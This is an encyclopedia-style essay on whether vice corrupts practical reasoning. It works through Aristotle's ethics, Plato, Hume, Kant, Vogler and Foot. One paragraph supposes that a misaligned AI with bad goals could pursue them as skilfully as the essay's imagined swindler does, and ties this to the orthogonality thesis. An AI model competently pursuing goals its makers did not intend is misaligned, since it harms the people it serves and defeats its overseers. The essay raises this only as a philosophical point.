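# The claim that vice corrupts perception and practical reasoning

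## Virtue, vice and practical reasoning in Aristotle

In moral philosophy, the claim that vice corrupts perception and practical reasoning means that a settled bad character makes people worse at seeing what matters in a situation and working out what to do. The classic version comes from the Greek philosopher Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, a treatise on how to live well from around 350 BC, and later versions borrow much of its vocabulary. The supposed extent of the damage is much less clear, partly because people use the same sentence to make several different claims. Aristotle's own distinctions help distinguish those claims.

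### Character as a trained disposition

Aristotle holds that virtues and vices are both dispositions (*hexeis*), or settled tendencies to feel and choose in certain ways. He argues for this by elimination in Book 2 of the *Ethics*, assuming that everything in the soul is a feeling, a capacity or a disposition. Virtues can't be feelings, because people aren't praised or blamed simply for getting angry, though they are blamed for the way they get angry. Nor can virtues be capacities, such as the ability to feel anger, because people have those by nature and nobody is good or bad by nature. That leaves dispositions. A hot-headed person, for example, tends to feel anger too strongly, and someone who tends to feel it too weakly is also in a bad condition.

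People get these dispositions by practice. Aristotle writes earlier in *Book 2* that people become builders by building, lyre-players by playing the lyre, and just by doing just things. Practice also produces bad builders and bad lyre-players, and it produces vice in the same way. A man who keeps cheating in his dealings becomes unjust. Vice is hard to reverse. According to *Book 3*, an unjust person can't become just by wishing it, any more than someone who has dropped a stone down a hole can get it back. Aristotle still holds the unjust person responsible, because he could have avoided becoming unjust, just as the other person could have kept hold of the stone.

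Aristotle's emphasis on training breaks with Plato's early dialogues, where virtue is a kind of knowledge and vice is a lack of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Aristotle's Ethics* explains. On Plato's view, vice is itself an intellectual failure, so it would be odd to ask whether vice leads to one. Aristotle traces vice to badly trained feelings, so he has to explain how those feelings damage a person's thinking and how far the damage extends.

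### Four people and a third helping

Suppose four people at a dinner have each eaten two platefuls, as much as is good for them, and the host offers them each a third.

The temperate guest (temperance is the virtue that governs bodily pleasures) doesn't want a third helping and declines it. The self-controlled guest wants it but thinks he shouldn't have it, and refuses. The weak-willed guest also thinks he shouldn't have it, but eats it anyway and is annoyed with himself afterwards. The intemperate guest thinks he should take any pleasure within reach, so he eats it without regret.

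| State of character | Wants the third helping? | Thinks he or she should eat it? | Eats it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue (here, temperance) | No | No | No |
| Self-control (*enkrateia*, or "continence") | Yes | No | No |
| Weakness of will (*akrasia*, or "incontinence") | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vice (here, intemperance) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The dinner party is a modern illustration, but the contrasts in the table are Aristotle's, from the ninth section of *Book 7*. The host can't tell the weak-willed guest from the intemperate one by watching what they eat, because the difference is in their judgement. Only the intemperate guest thinks he should pursue the pleasure.

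A good deal follows from that one difference. Vice goes along with a person's decision and weakness of will goes against it, as Aristotle puts it in the preceding section of *Book 7*. That is why the weak-willed person has regrets and the intemperate person, at least at the time, has none. It is also why Aristotle thinks the weak-willed person is the easier one to cure: he already holds the right view and needs help living up to it. The intemperate person would have to change his mind about what is worth having, and Aristotle doubts that argument can bring that about. He compares vice to a chronic disease like consumption, and weakness of will to epilepsy, which comes in attacks. Vice, he adds, is "unconscious of itself". (He is not wholly consistent here. Elsewhere in the *Ethics* he portrays bad people as deeply divided and sorry afterwards.)

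Aristotle thinks most people are neither fully virtuous nor fully vicious. In Book 7, chapter 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he places the majority somewhere between self-control and the lack of it, leaning towards the worse. Many people who behave badly are therefore weak rather than vicious in his strict sense, which means doing wrong by choice and without inner protest.

### Wish, deliberation and decision

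Aristotle's account of how thinking leads to action helps show where vice enters a person's thinking. It begins with a wish, which is a desire for an end such as health or a good reputation. In Book 3, Aristotle asks whether people wish for what is good or for what merely seems good to them, and he finds both answers awkward. If people wish only for what is really good, then a man who chooses badly never wished for what he was after. If they wish for whatever seems good, then nothing is by nature worth wishing for. He concludes that each person wishes for what appears good to him, and that what appears good to a good person really is good. To a bad person any random thing may appear good, much as illness changes what tastes bitter or sweet.

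The person then deliberates, which means looking for a way to reach the end. In the third section of *Book 3*, Aristotle says that a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. Each takes the end for granted and looks for the means. Someone deliberating works backwards from the result they want, asking what would produce it, then what would produce that, until they reach something they can do themselves. Aristotle compares this to analysing a geometrical construction, where the last step in the analysis is the first step in the drawing. If a necessary step turns out to be impossible, such as raising money when there is no way to get it, the person gives up.

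Deliberation ends in a decision (*prohairesis*, which many translators render as "choice"). Aristotle defines it as a deliberate desire for something in one's power. A decision arises from both desire and reasoning, and for it to be good, the reasoning must be true and the desire right.

Finding "what leads to the end" can include working out what the end amounts to, so reason does more than serve ends that come from somewhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the goal is a just settlement of a quarrel, somebody has to determine what justice would be in this quarrel, and purely instrumental calculation can't do that. Aristotle also argues at length about what happiness consists in. Still, on any given occasion a person starts from some fairly concrete aim, like helping a friend, and that aim comes mostly from their character.

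### The practical syllogism

Aristotle sometimes lays out the thinking behind an action as an argument, which commentators call the practical syllogism. Like an ordinary syllogism, it has two premises, one about what to pursue and one about the case at hand, but it ends in an action rather than a belief.

In chapter 7 of *De Motu Animalium*, a short work on how animals move, Aristotle illustrates practical reasoning with the example of a coat. I need a covering, and a coat is a covering, so I need a coat. I ought to make what I need, so I make a coat. If making the coat requires something else first, and that requires something else again, I begin with the earliest step. The premises are "of the good and of the possible", meaning that they supply a reason to act and a way to do so. People skip obvious steps, so a man who thinks that walking is good for human beings doesn't stop to remind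 himself that he is human.

The scheme makes the difference between the dinner guests more precise. In the third section of *Book 7*, Aristotle uses the premise that one ought to taste everything sweet. A person who believes this and sees that the thing in front of him is sweet will taste it unless something prevents him. His reasoning contains no logical error. The intemperate guest reasons in roughly the same way, except that his premise covers every pleasure at hand.

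The weak-willed guest is harder to explain, since he believes that he should not eat the thing and then eats it. Aristotle explains this by distinguishing two senses of "know". A person can have knowledge without using it, as people do when they are asleep or drunk. The weak-willed guest has a general belief against eating sweets, but he also believes that sweet things are pleasant and that this is one of them. His appetite then keeps him from grasping how the general belief applies to the food in front of him. He may still say that he should not eat it, but Aristotle compares him to a drunk reciting the verses of Empedocles, a philosopher-poet, because his words do not affect what he does. When the appetite passes, he can use his knowledge again. The intemperate guest has no such knowledge to recover, because his general belief was wrong to begin with.

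An argument with two premises can go wrong at either one. In Aristotle's example, someone deciding whether to drink some water may not know that all heavy water is bad, or may not know that this water is heavy. Aristotle also thinks general knowledge is of little use without particular knowledge. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less able to promote health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Recognising particulars is closer to perception than to proof, and it takes time to learn. Aristotle observes that young people can excel at mathematics, but nobody expects them to have practical wisdom, because they lack experience.

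### Practical wisdom and cleverness

Practical wisdom (*phronesis*, "prudence" in some translations) is, for Aristotle, excellence in reasoning about how to act. A person who has it deliberates well about what makes for a good life as a whole, not just about what makes for health or strength. In *Book 6*, section 5, he defines it as a disposition, involving reason, to reach the truth about action where human goods and evils are at stake. His example is the Athenian statesman Pericles, who could see what was good for himself and for people in general.

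Cleverness (*deinotēs*) is skill at reaching a target, whether good or bad. Aristotle writes in the twelfth section of Book 6 that cleverness deserves praise if the target is noble and is "ruthless" (in W. D. Ross's older translation, "mere smartness") if the target is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, since a person with fine aims and no idea how to achieve them is not wise. But it also requires good ends, which come from virtue. Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good, because wickedness deceives people about the ends their reasoning starts from.

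Two side remarks show how sharply Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom. In the tenth section of *Book 7*, he says that a clever person can be weak-willed but a practically wise person cannot, because practical wisdom includes acting on what one knows. He also says that a craftsman who errs on purpose is better at his craft than one who errs by accident, whereas doing wrong on purpose counts against a person's practical wisdom.

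Aristotle's definition of practical wisdom includes having good ends, so his claim that vicious people lack it is weaker than it sounds. It implies that they have bad ends, but not that they are any worse at logic, planning or predicting what other people will do. Most people have these skills in mind when they say that somebody reasons badly.

### Three things the claim can mean

The claim that vice makes people reason badly could mean at least three things, and we can use the practical syllogism to sort them by which part of the reasoning is at fault.

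The fault could be in the premise about what to pursue. On this version, the claim about aims, vice makes a person wrong about which ends are worth pursuing. This is the version Aristotle clearly holds.

Vice could instead corrupt the premise about the case at hand. According to the claim about noticing, vice makes a person miss or misread morally important features of a situation. A callous host, for example, might sincerely want all his guests to enjoy themselves but never notice that one of them is close to tears. Aristotle provides part of the basis for this claim when he says that older people have an "eye" for what to do, though in that remark he credits the eye to experience rather than good character.

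The fault could also lie in thinking itself. The claim about reasoning in general is that vice makes a person worse at reasoning about any subject, including how to get what they want. This is by far the boldest of the three claims, and Aristotle gives it little support. He says in Book 6 that pleasure and pain can ruin someone's judgement about what to do, but not their judgement that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles.

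A swindler can have bad aims and still reason well in general. Suppose a man wants to take the savings of several hundred retired people. He works backwards from this aim, as Aristotle describes. They will hand over their money only if they trust him, and they will trust him if their friends have already made money with him. He therefore needs a few early investors who boast about their returns, which he can pay out of later investors' deposits. All of this requires a respectable address, which he can arrange today, so he rents an office. He keeps careful accounts, correctly predicts which questions a regulator will ask, and leaves the country a month before the scheme collapses.

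Assuming that other people's savings are not worth having on these terms, the claim about aims is true of this man, because he is wrong about what to pursue and all his planning starts from that error. But he has planned very well, so the claim about reasoning in general is false of him. Aristotle allows for such a man in the ninth section of *Book 6*, where he writes that a clever bad person will reach his goal, and in that sense will have deliberated correctly, but will have got himself "a great evil".

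The claim about noticing is harder to settle in his case. He sees at once that a widow is lonely, and he exploits it. Whether he has missed something depends on whether seeing her loneliness properly includes seeing it as a reason not to exploit her.

We can't infer from one imaginary swindler what vicious people are usually like. Perhaps most real ones are careless or fool themselves, so that bad aims and bad planning tend to go together. But establishing that would take evidence about actual people, because it doesn't follow from the claim about aims.

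The difference matters for AI because only the claim that vice corrupts reasoning in general predicts that a misaligned AI would be worse at the tasks it is set. An AI is misaligned if its goals or conduct depart from what its makers intended or from what is good for people. If vice corrupts only aims, an AI with terrible goals could be as good at reaching them as the swindler is. This fits the orthogonality thesis, the view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

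## How vice corrupts a person's aims

Aristotle thinks that people like the swindler acquire their bad aims through practice. They do bad things until they enjoy them, and keep enjoying them until they think them worth doing. He never sets this account out in one place, so readers have to assemble it from passages in Books 3, 6 and 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Scholars cite these passages by the page, column and line of Immanuel Bekker's nineteenth-century edition of the Greek, so 1151a15 means page 1151, left-hand column, line 15.

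### From indulgence to decision

The account begins with the claim that practice produces states of character. Aristotle's example for intemperance, in Book 3 (1114a4–10), is spending one's time drinking, and he thinks only a senseless person could fail to know what that leads to. But the change is slow, and although a drinker controls each drink, he can't watch his character change, just as he couldn't watch an illness take hold.

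A bad habit changes what a person enjoys. Aristotle says in *The Nicomachean Ethics* that each state of character has its own ideas of what is noble and pleasant (1113a31), so a man who drinks every night will find a sober evening dull even if his neighbour doesn't. He then starts to mistake the pleasant for the good. Aristotle says most people go wrong this way, choosing what is pleasant as if it were good and avoiding pain as if it were bad (1113a33–b2).

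People wish for what appears good to them, so the drinker, who before only craved drink, now wishes for it as something worth having. Aristotle says that decisions arise partly from desire (1139a31–33), so this new wish also affects everything he decides for the sake of drink.

The step from "pleasant" to "good" most needs defending, because the weak-willed guest at the dinner never takes it, however much he wants the third helping. So strong appetite isn't enough to change a person's mind about what is worth having. Aristotle does at least say that the character comes before the conviction. At 1151a11–14 in *Book 7*, the intemperate person is convinced that he should pursue excessive pleasures because he is the sort of person who pursues them.

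Aristotle doesn't explain how the conviction forms. Rachel Barney's *Becoming Bad* (2020) proposes that a bad person uses his reason all along to make excuses and deny what is awkward, which hides the right ends from him and keeps the habit going. On her reading, badness belongs to the non-rational part of the soul but only becomes a stable disposition once reason is also involved. That would explain why the weak-willed guest is still curable, since he has the appetite but hasn't yet convinced himself that he should indulge it.

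Solis (2025), in *Curable and Incurable Vice in Aristotle*, points to Aristotle's remark at 1148a18–22 that the intemperate person pursues pleasures even when he has little or no appetite for them. His conviction that he should pursue them is enough to move him. Solis imagines a man called Igor who grew up fond of pleasure, had every chance to indulge, and never met anyone whose example might have changed him. As Igor's reason matured, he built his idea of a good life around getting as much pleasure as possible, and nothing in his upbringing gave him a reason to doubt it.

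Igor's case also raises a problem for Aristotle about responsibility. If everyone pursues what appears good, and character determines what appears good, it is hard to see how anyone can help what he pursues. Aristotle replies to this objection (1114a31) that people are partly responsible for their characters, and so partly responsible for how things appear to them. Otherwise, recognizing what is truly good would depend on an inborn ability, and virtue would be no more voluntary than vice. This reply works better for someone who started drinking at thirty than for someone whose parents gave him wine at ten. But the dispute is about blame, and Igor's aims went wrong in the same way whether or not he could have helped it.

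### The end as a starting point

The Greek word *archē* means both a beginning and a principle, and Aristotle relies on both senses. The end a person aims at explains the action and is also where the reasoning begins.

In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1140b11–20), Aristotle connects temperance to practical wisdom with a pun that Plato had also made. Temperance (*sōphrosunē*) preserves (*sōzei*) practical wisdom (*phronēsis*). Someone whom pleasure or pain has ruined fails to see the starting point of action, which is the goal he ought to choose and do everything for. Aristotle concludes that vice destroys this starting point.

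Aristotle returns to the subject at 1144a23–b1, after describing cleverness. He says that practical wisdom is a state that the "eye of the soul" acquires only with the help of virtue. The eye seems to be cleverness itself, so a clever villain has the eye, but untrained. Reasoning about action starts from a premise of the form "since the end, and what is best, is such-and-such". Aristotle lets the end be anything for the sake of argument, but he holds that only a good person sees what it really is, and that a wicked person is deceived about it. The syllogism has the same form whatever the end is, so a person who starts from the wrong end can't discover the mistake by checking the logic.

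Commentators disagree about which part of the mind sets a person's ends. At 1144a7–9, Aristotle writes that virtue makes the target right and practical wisdom makes the things that lead to it right. Some take this to mean that desire alone sets ends and reason only looks for means, a view they call Humean, after David Hume. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* objects that Aristotle uses the same construction at 1144a20 to say that virtue makes the *decision* right. A decision comes out of deliberation, so virtue can't make it right alone, and we shouldn't assume that virtue makes the target right alone either. On the Humean reading, vice damages desire but not reason, whereas if the objection is correct, vice also damages reason's grasp of ends.

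Aristotle compares action with mathematics at 1151a15–19. He says that virtue preserves the starting point and vice destroys it, and that the end in action is like the hypotheses in mathematics. A geometer doesn't prove the assumptions that proofs begin from. People don't learn starting points through argument in either field. In action, they come to hold the right opinion about them through virtue, whether natural or acquired by habit.

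A builder who believes that pi is exactly 3 will calculate the volume of every round tank about 4.5 per cent too small, even if he makes no mistakes in his arithmetic. Nobody can correct him by checking his multiplication. He will discover the error when he fills the first tank, but it isn't obvious what would show a person that their aim is wrong.

This account fits overindulgence in food and drink best. It also covers cowardice, because Aristotle mentions pain alongside pleasure, and swindling, if we accept his remark in Book 5 (1130b4) that injustice in the narrow sense is motivated by the pleasure of gain. It fits less well with a fanatic who sleeps on the floor, eats bread and gives all his time to a murderous cause. His aims are as bad as anyone's, but he seems to have got them from a teacher or a book, and it is hard to argue that pleasure misled him.

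### The same evening with two first premises

Suppose Ruth is temperate, Martin is intemperate, and they are at the same wedding. It is half past ten, and the last train leaves in twenty minutes. The bar will serve free wine until midnight, and a taxi home costs £60. Both like the wine and have promised to help a friend move house at eight the next morning.

They also agree that anyone who stays for the wine will miss the train, pay for the taxi, and turn up at the friend's house late and ill, if at all. Ruth thinks people should enjoy such things as far as their health and their obligations to others allow. Martin thinks people should take whatever pleasure is within reach. Ruth fetches her coat, while Martin checks that he has £60 and holds out his glass.

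Ruth and Martin could each reason from the other's aim. If someone asked Ruth what a person who cared only about the wine should do, she would say to stay and take a taxi. If someone asked Martin how to be fit to carry a sofa at eight, he would say to catch the train. Martin also responds to news as well as Ruth does. If he heard that the taxi drivers were on strike, he would change his plan at once, perhaps by taking a bottle to the station, but he would keep the same aim.

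In real life, the difference is seldom confined to one premise. Martin might start telling himself that the friend has plenty of other helpers, and then he and Ruth would also disagree about the facts. But his first premise doesn't require this, and he can have another glass while knowing exactly how badly he is letting his friend down.

### What vice leaves alone

Aristotle's example of something people can judge correctly despite pleasure and pain, the triangle, is extreme. Nearly everything people reason about falls between geometry and the ends of life, including what wine does to the liver and how a friend will take a broken promise. Aristotle says in the same passage that the damage is to judgements "about what is to be done". A reader could take that broadly enough to cover Martin's calculations about the taxi.

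Two other passages count against the broad reading. In one, at 1142b18–20 in *Book 6*, Aristotle describes a clever bad person who reaches his goal. He then gives the opposite case, in which a person reaches the right conclusion about what to do through a syllogism with a false premise. So a person's calculation can be good when his end is bad, and the reverse, and Aristotle calls deliberation excellent only when both are good. But he says only that a bad person will calculate correctly "if he is clever", and he doesn't indicate how many bad people are clever.

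The other passage, at 1150a1–8 near the end of the sixth section of *Book 7*, is about harm. Aristotle compares vice with the condition of a beast. The beast is more alarming but less evil, because it has no better part to go bad. Reason is a source of movement, and a thing without such a source can do less damage. He concludes that a bad person will do "ten thousand times as much evil as a beast".

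Aristotle makes a similar point in the *Politics* (1253a31–37). He says that human beings are the best of animals when fully developed and the worst when cut off from law and justice. His reason is that injustice is hardest to deal with when it is armed, and human beings are born armed. The weapons are presumably capacities such as speech and calculation, since according to the *Ethics* nobody could put practical wisdom itself to bad use.

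Both remarks would make little sense if Aristotle thought that vice ruined all of a person's reasoning, because wicked people would then lack the means to do much harm. Vice might still make a person less skilled, since a bad man could lose much of his ability to reason and remain far more dangerous than a wolf. But the remarks make it hard to cite Aristotle in support of the view that wicked people must be incompetent.

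### Why habit should lead to the truth

The weakest part of the account may be its reliance on good habits. Igor thinks pleasure is the point of life and Ruth disagrees, but both hold their opinions because of how they grew up. If Igor's upbringing discredits his opinion, a defender of the account has to explain why Ruth's doesn't discredit hers.

One reply is that this account makes habit too mechanical. Some philosophers see a "paradox of moral education" in Aristotle, since drilling habits into children looks like a poor way to produce thoughtful adults. Vigani (2024), in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, answers that forming habits needn't hinder reflection and is part of how virtuous people come to see the world correctly. *Aristotle on the nature of ethos and ethismos* likewise argues that calling the process "non-rational" is misleading. Aristotle's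 own comparison with building suggests something similar, since an apprentice who lays bricks not only gets stronger but also learns to tell a sound wall from a bad one.

That is a fair answer to the charge that habit is mindless, but it doesn't settle whose habits are right. The apprentice can tell that a wall was built badly when it falls down, whereas Martin's view of life may never fail in any way that he would count as failure.

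Aristotle has a better reply available, though he doesn't spell it out. The two upbringings aren't on a par if one distorts a person's judgement and the other prevents that distortion. Pleasure looks good whether or not it is good, so anyone who lets it guide him will be wrong in a predictable direction. Good training prevents this error. This reply fits the word "preserves" in the remark about temperance. It fits the passage on mathematics less well, because there virtue *teaches* right opinion, which is more than leaving a person's judgement undisturbed.

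The reply also depends on the premise that pleasure isn't the good, which Martin disputes. The astronomer and mathematician Eudoxus also argued that pleasure *is* the good. Aristotle says in Book 10 (1172b9–18) that people found the argument persuasive mainly because of Eudoxus's character. He had a reputation for exceptional self-restraint, so he didn't seem to be pleading for his own tastes. His case is a difficulty for the claim that the right end is evident to the good person. Perhaps he lived by a better premise than the one he defended. The claim could then still hold for practice, but good habits wouldn't reliably give people true theories about ends.

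### The good person as measure

At 1113a32–33 Aristotle calls the good person the "norm and measure" of what is noble and pleasant. One could object that this is circular, because what is really good is what appears good to a good person, and a good person is someone to whom really good things appear good. Vogler (2023), in *Aquinas on Practical Wisdom*, describes the same pattern on a larger scale. Right desire and correct practical knowledge each seem to be the measure of the other, and having the moral virtues and having practical wisdom each seem to require the other.

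In the surrounding lines, Aristotle says that the good person "discerns each thing correctly" and differs from others most by seeing the truth. This implies that there is already a truth to see, which the good person's approval does not create. So Aristotle does not seem to be defining the good as whatever good people approve of, a definition that would make the complaint succeed.

But we know which thermometers work because we have other ways of telling hot from cold, and it is reasonable to ask for a similar check here. In his medical comparison, Aristotle says that what is really healthy or sweet is what is so for people in good condition. A doctor can usually tell who is ill without first settling what honey tastes like, so this isn't circular. For the comparison to hold, Aristotle needs a description of a person in good condition that doesn't already mention having the right ends. In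 Book 1 he looks for it in the characteristic activity of human beings, which is living by reason. That narrows the description, but Martin also lives by reason, in a way. Vogler says that Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who took over much of Aristotle's ethics, grounded practical wisdom in an understanding of human nature fairly different from Aristotle's. Anyone who uses Aristotle's argument needs some such grounding.

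A separate worry, which is easier to answer, is how anyone could begin to acquire virtue or wisdom if each requires the other. Children can pick up right opinions about ends from good habits, as the passage on mathematics allows, well before they can deliberate wisely. Full virtue and practical wisdom could then develop together.

So the account can be circular and still be true, but the circularity limits its use. Ruth can use the account to explain to a third person what has happened to Martin, but not to convince Martin, who will say that things have appeared rightly to him all along. Aristotle would probably not mind, since he doesn't think argument teaches starting points.

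### Destroying the starting point or replacing it

Aristotle says twice that vice destroys the starting point of practical reasoning, and once that it deceives people about it. These seem to be different effects, since destruction would leave a person with nothing to reason from, while deception would leave him reasoning from the wrong starting point.

Jozef Müller comes close to the first view in a 2015 article. As Solis reports it, Müller's vicious person has no real commitments and no guiding idea of a good life. Observers may notice that he always pursues pleasure and call that his principle, but he does not hold it as a principle himself. When he falls ill, he will exercise and give up sweets because being well strikes him as most pleasant at that moment. This looks like valuing health, but he will abandon the regime when the illness passes.

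Solis replies that this omits too much of what Aristotle means by a wish, which is a desire for something *as good* and not merely as pleasant now. He also points to 1152a20–24, where Aristotle compares the weak-willed person to a city that has good laws but ignores them, and the vicious person to a city that follows its bad laws. On Müller's view, the second city should often change its laws, but Aristotle doesn't say that it does.

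Solis has the better of this, at least for the intemperate person of Book 7. Vice in that book involves acting by decision, and a decision needs an end to start from. The clever bad man of Book 6 also "sets before himself" the thing he goes on to get. It is easy enough to fit "destroys" into this reading: the true starting point has gone, and a false one is doing its work. (In Book 9 Aristotle describes bad people who are at war with themselves, and they fit it less comfortably.)

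How much vice impairs a person depends on which view is right. If a vicious person has no ends of his own, only a run of passing attractions, he would have trouble saving money or keeping an appointment, and his vice would make him worse at getting almost anything. If he has a false end and sticks to it, he would not have this trouble, at least not for that reason.

### Good opinions without practical wisdom

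Oddly, Aristotle won't call the self-controlled guest at the dinner practically wise, even though the guest makes the right decision and sticks to it. The explanation for vicious people, that vice has destroyed their starting point, doesn't apply to him. Aristotle says at 1151a24–26 that even the weak-willed person keeps his starting point, which is the best thing in him.

Müller, in *Neither Virtue nor Vice*, reviews the main attempts to explain this. Terence Irwin answers that weak-willed and self-controlled people have the right idea of the good but apply it badly. On his account, the weak-willed person doesn't keep his life as a whole steadily in mind, and the self-controlled person does the right thing but resents what he has to give up. Müller objects that Aristotle ties practical wisdom to what a person knows, not to how well he applies it.

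In *Why does Aristotle Think that Ethical Virtue is Required for Practical Wisdom?* (2012), Ursula Coope argues that the self-controlled person's fault is that he takes no rational pleasure in an action's being fine, or noble. As Müller explains her view, people can only aim at what they find pleasant, so the fineness of refusing the food can't be the self-controlled guest's reason for refusing it. He must have some other reason, such as his health. Coope recognizes that this leaves unclear why someone who took exactly the right pleasure in fine actions, but still had unruly appetites, would lack practical wisdom.

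Agnes Callard instead gives up the premise that the self-controlled person lacks practical wisdom. She sees no good reason to deny it to him, whatever Aristotle says, if he knows what is good and decides and acts accordingly.

Müller denies that self-controlled and weak-willed people know the good at all. He cites a passage in Aristotle's *Eudemian Ethics* (1224b16–21) where the self-controlled person enjoys the thought that he will benefit later or is already benefiting by being healthy, and the weak-willed person is pained by the thought that he will fare badly. Neither is thinking about what is fine or shameful. Müller concludes that they picture the good in terms of bodily pleasure, as intemperate people do, while remaining committed to virtue without properly understanding it. This gives Aristotle a single explanation for everyone who lacks practical wisdom, which is that they are all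 wrong about ends, some much more than others. But Müller then has to explain what the "best thing" that survives in the weak-willed person is, if it isn't knowledge of the good. It could be a true opinion that he doesn't understand.

*Reason in Action in Aristotle* compares acting justly to speaking a language. In its example, a woman in a bar is speaking Spanish, and someone at the next table who likes the sound of it copies her perfectly. A Spanish speaker would understand them both, but only the woman is speaking Spanish, because only her sounds express knowledge of the language. Similarly, if a person does what a just person would do, but does it because the law requires it or because someone told him to, he has not yet acted justly.

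Aristotle puts most people somewhere between self-control and weakness of will, so by that standard they lack practical wisdom on all these readings except Callard's. Many of them are still good doctors, builders and geometers.

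## Whether a person with bad aims must be reasoning badly

On Aristotle's account, a person with bad ends lacks practical wisdom however well he calculates. That leaves open whether a bad end is a mistake in reasoning, like a wrong sum, or some other kind of fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes practical reason as the capacity to settle by reflection what one is to do. Most people agree that a man who decides to rob a bank has settled this wrongly, but philosophers disagree about whether he reasoned badly.

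### Rogues, knaves and devils

Plato recognised that wicked people can be clever. In the *Republic* (518d–519b), Socrates points out that clever rogues see keenly whatever they turn their attention to. Because their sight serves vice, the better they see, the more harm they do. Socrates thinks that greed and gluttony hang on the soul like lead weights and drag its gaze downwards. If someone had cut the weights away in childhood, the same people would see the truth just as keenly. Plato does think the rogue is making a terrible mistake by looking at the wrong things, but the remedy is to turn him round, since his eyesight is already good.

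In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume describes a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is usually the best policy but cheats when he can gain a good deal without doing much damage to society. Hume admits that it will be hard to find an answer that convinces someone who thinks this reasoning needs one. He can say only that an honest person's heart rebels against it. This fits his view that reason alone doesn't set ends. In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, he wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger.

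Hume adds that knaves often ruin themselves. They mean to cheat in moderation, but a tempting chance leads them to take too much, and they permanently lose their reputation. This is a claim about what usually happens to knaves, so it could be true even if a very careful knave makes no mistake.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant says that even a nation of devils could set up a state, so long as they had understanding. Each devil wants laws to protect him but secretly wants to exempt himself from them. The devils need a constitution that sets these private wishes against one another, so that everyone behaves in public as if he were good. A devil who hopes to evade his own taxes might still vote for strict tax inspectors, because he expects the other devils to evade theirs.

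Kant doesn't belong wholly on this side, however, because he also thought that the basic principle of morality was the basic principle of practical reasoning. As *A Realistic Practical Conclusion* points out, he thought, like Aristotle, that being ethically sound goes together with having a practical reason that works properly. So his devils have plenty of reason in one sense, but very little in the sense that includes morality.

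### Vogler on capital vice

Candace Vogler's *Reasonably Vicious* makes the fullest modern case that vicious people needn't be reasoning badly. She gives a shorter version in an online seminar, *Ordinary Evil* (2003). She objects that philosophers nearly always blame unethical action on rashness, weakness of will or ignorance of the greater good, all of which make wrongdoing a failure of reason. Vogler thinks a person with a settled vice may suffer from none of these, and she bases her argument on the work of Thomas Aquinas.

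Aquinas held that whatever people pursue, they pursue as good in some way, because it is pleasant, useful or fitting. This includes wicked people. A swindler wants money, which really is worth having. In *Reasonably Vicious*, Vogler develops this idea into a complete classification of reasons for acting. She also draws on Elizabeth Anscombe, a twentieth-century British philosopher who wrote about intention, to argue that means-end reasons set the standard for practical rationality. Roughly, someone acts rationally if what he does is a sensible way to get what he wants.

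She then turns to what Aquinas called the capital vices: pride, avarice, gluttony, lust, anger, envy and acedia. (Acedia is often translated as "sloth", but Vogler explains that it means finding some spiritual good painful to contemplate, so even a very busy person can have it.) These vices are "capital" because other vices serve them. People deceive in order to defraud, and they defraud in order to pile up money, which is the goal of avarice. Aquinas distinguishes this from the case of a sinner who happens to be fond of two different sins. Fraud is linked to avarice by the goals of the two vices, whoever has them, so a miser who learns to lie is acting systematically.

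Vogler adds that people cultivate a capital vice and that having one shows strength of will, which rules out rashness and weakness. To rule out ignorance, she asks us to imagine trying to persuade an envious woman to support justice. We tell her that everybody, including her, would be better off in a just society. But other people's well-being hurts her, because it reminds her of what she lacks and stops her enjoying what she has. A society full of thriving people would therefore mean "infinitely multiplied sites of pain". Promising her a share of the benefits wouldn't help, because envy has spoiled her ability to enjoy them. She understands our argument and, given what she cares about, is right to reject it.

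Aquinas thought that the envious woman was making a mistake. He believed that God made human beings for an everlasting life of contemplating God, and that wicked people miscalculate by giving this up for something that won't last. Without this theology, Vogler argues, we have no guarantee that the woman has any end that justice would serve. Vogler prefers to be strict about which ends we ascribe to people, rather than insist that deep down the woman wants what is good for human beings and is muddled about it. Some of the woman's ends are simply unethical. In an abstract published by the University of Chicago (2002), Vogler concludes that acting from capital vice "need betray no defect of practical reason".

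Vogler claims that vicious people need not reason badly, but she doesn't claim that they usually reason well. She agrees that some genuine goods are out of reach for the deeply vicious. An Aristotelian might reply that a person who can't enjoy any good fortune has arranged her life badly, and that this is her mistake in reasoning. Vogler answers that the habits that put those goods out of reach also tend to suppress the wish for them. This is more convincing for avarice than for envy, because the envious woman is in pain and would presumably like it to stop. She may have a good reason to get rid of her envy if she can, but that doesn't show that she reasons badly about justice while she still has it.

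The larger weakness is that Vogler judges rationality by how well actions serve a person's ends. Anyone who thinks reason must also get the ends right will reject that test.

### Foot and the tight corner

The Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot gave three answers over her career to the question of whether a person with bad aims must be reasoning badly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018). In 1959 she argued that everyone has reason to be just because justice is in each person's own interest. She thought people need the virtues for much the same reason that they need sound limbs. The difficulty was what she called the "tight corner", where a person might lose everything by acting justly.

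By 1972 Philippa Foot had changed her mind and held that morality gives reasons only to people with the relevant desires, such as a concern for others. She compared it with etiquette, where a rule against discussing money applies even to someone who doesn't care about manners, but he isn't irrational if he breaks it. Similarly, a man who rejects morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency".

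Foot changed her mind again in *Natural Goodness* (2001). As she told Alex Voorhoeve in *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009), her new starting point was the way people judge plants and animals. A peacock with a dull tail is defective, because peacocks need their colours to find a mate. A blue tit without its patch of blue would only be unusual, because as far as she knew the patch plays no such part in its life. She thought that we judge human beings in the same way. We depend on being able to trust one another, so there is something wrong with a person to whom a promise means nothing. On her view, the defect extends to his practical reasoning, because recognizing considerations such as a promise is part of what practical reasoning is for. *Foot's Natural Goodness and the Good of Nature* (2002) quotes her description of goodness as "a necessary condition of practical rationality".

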